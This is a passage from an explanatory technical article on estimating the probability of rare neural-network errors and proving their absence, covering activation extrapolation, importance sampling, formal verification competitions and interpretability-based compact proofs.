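- **Activation extrapolation** never has to find an input that causes the rare output. Its main version records the model's internal activity just before the final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

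The two importance sampling methods did best, with the position-by-position method better on smaller models and the random walk better on larger ones. Activation extrapolation came next, and a simple method that assumed a normal distribution was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

Treating uncorrelated parts as independent can give wrong probabilities, as parity shows. x₁, x₂ and x₁ XOR x₂ are uncorrelated in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Treating all three as independent would give 1, 1, 1 a probability of 1/8, although it never occurs.

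Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some inputs are impossible to find in practice. They give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

Later work has tried to make these estimates more reliable. In 2025, Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from the trend in the largest measured probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of six stages has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has occurred, the whole event has a 1 in a million chance. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the target word, copies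 them and makes small random changes to the copies.

This method often beat the strongest earlier one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could score better because it tended to overestimate. The new method samples from a fitted model of the internal activity, so a poor fit still biases the result. The experiments also used small transformers.

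*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies related sampling methods to whole generated texts and measures parts of the distribution orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling can reach. Extreme outcomes were more common than a bell curve would predict, so estimates of their frequency that assume a bell curve could be far too low.

The estimated probability of a bad output could also become a training target, and lowering it may prevent errors that nobody has seen. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate depends on finding inputs that cause the error. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) explores an alternative that calculates a network's average output from its weights, without sampling any inputs. So far, the method has good accuracy guarantees only for networks with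 random starting weights, so it would not work well for a whole training run.

### Proving that there are no errors

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a set, even an infinite set. It involves calculating limits on each unit's output and using them to calculate limits for later units.

A network for XOR can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2h, where h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). We want to prove that its output stays below 0.5 when both inputs are between 0.85 and 1.

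1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 1.7 and 2, so 2h is between 1.4 and 2.
2. If we treat these two ranges separately, the output could be as high as 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. This doesn't prove the claim.
3. Split each input's range in half, which gives four smaller regions, and repeat the calculation. The highest possible output in any of them is now 0.45, so the claim is true.

The true maximum is 0.3. The first calculation gave too high a value because it didn't account for the sum and h rising together. Splitting the regions reduces this overestimate, but large networks may need an enormous number of splits.

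The strongest tools in the 2026 competition combine better versions of these limits with automatic splitting. Each problem ends in a proof, a counterexample or no result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are its results on some of them:

| network | weights and biases | what the tool has to check | settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | safety conditions across the whole allowed range of 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
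| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | rules about turn advice over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label after tiny changes to a given image | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same label after small changes to a given image | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | same label after specified changes to a given image | 18 of 18 |

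Size is therefore only part of the difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet even the small language model Qwen3-8B has almost 60 times as many weights. The proofs for VGGNet16 also cover only inputs close to particular images. A proof for all photographs would also need an exact definition of the right answer for each one, which parity has and image recognition does not.

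Training a network with later verification in mind helps. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of the images, a tool could prove that the classifier stayed right when every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%, which leaves about 11% where the classifier was right but a change within that limit could make it wrong. A network with the same design was right on only 57.2% of the original images and provably stable on 35.5% for changes of up to 8 steps.

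Verification tools can have bugs too. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than its rivals. But the designers of those problems had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so the problems are a poor test for false proofs. Ten of the same tool's results on other problems were marked incorrect. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding can also make a proof wrong, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision.

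AI has made these tools easier to build. Vibecheck, the runner-up, settled 3,108 of the main-track problems, and its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Proofs based on how a network works

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. For example, understanding the 20-bit counting network lets us check it completely with 21 tests. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs in the same way for trained networks, whose workings are less tidy.

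They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head. The head learned to give larger numbers much more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then to copy the number that received the most. Gross and colleagues used this mechanism to prove lower limits on accuracy:

| method of proof | approximate operations | average accuracy proved |
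|---|---|---|
| run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| analyse the network's three main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| use more of the mechanism to shorten the proof | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it is too loose to rule out rare errors. It guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%, which allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers across the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The actual number of wrong answers averaged about 13,000.

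The gap comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues had to assume that the irregularities combine in the worst possible way, even though they mostly have little effect. In networks with more parts, these worst-case assumptions can add up until the proof guarantees nothing useful.

These proofs also took a lot of manual work for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, which describes the activity in many layers of a network using one shared set of features. In a language model with 33 million weights, the method gave useful limits for individual feedforward layers, but the errors were too large to prove anything useful about the whole model.
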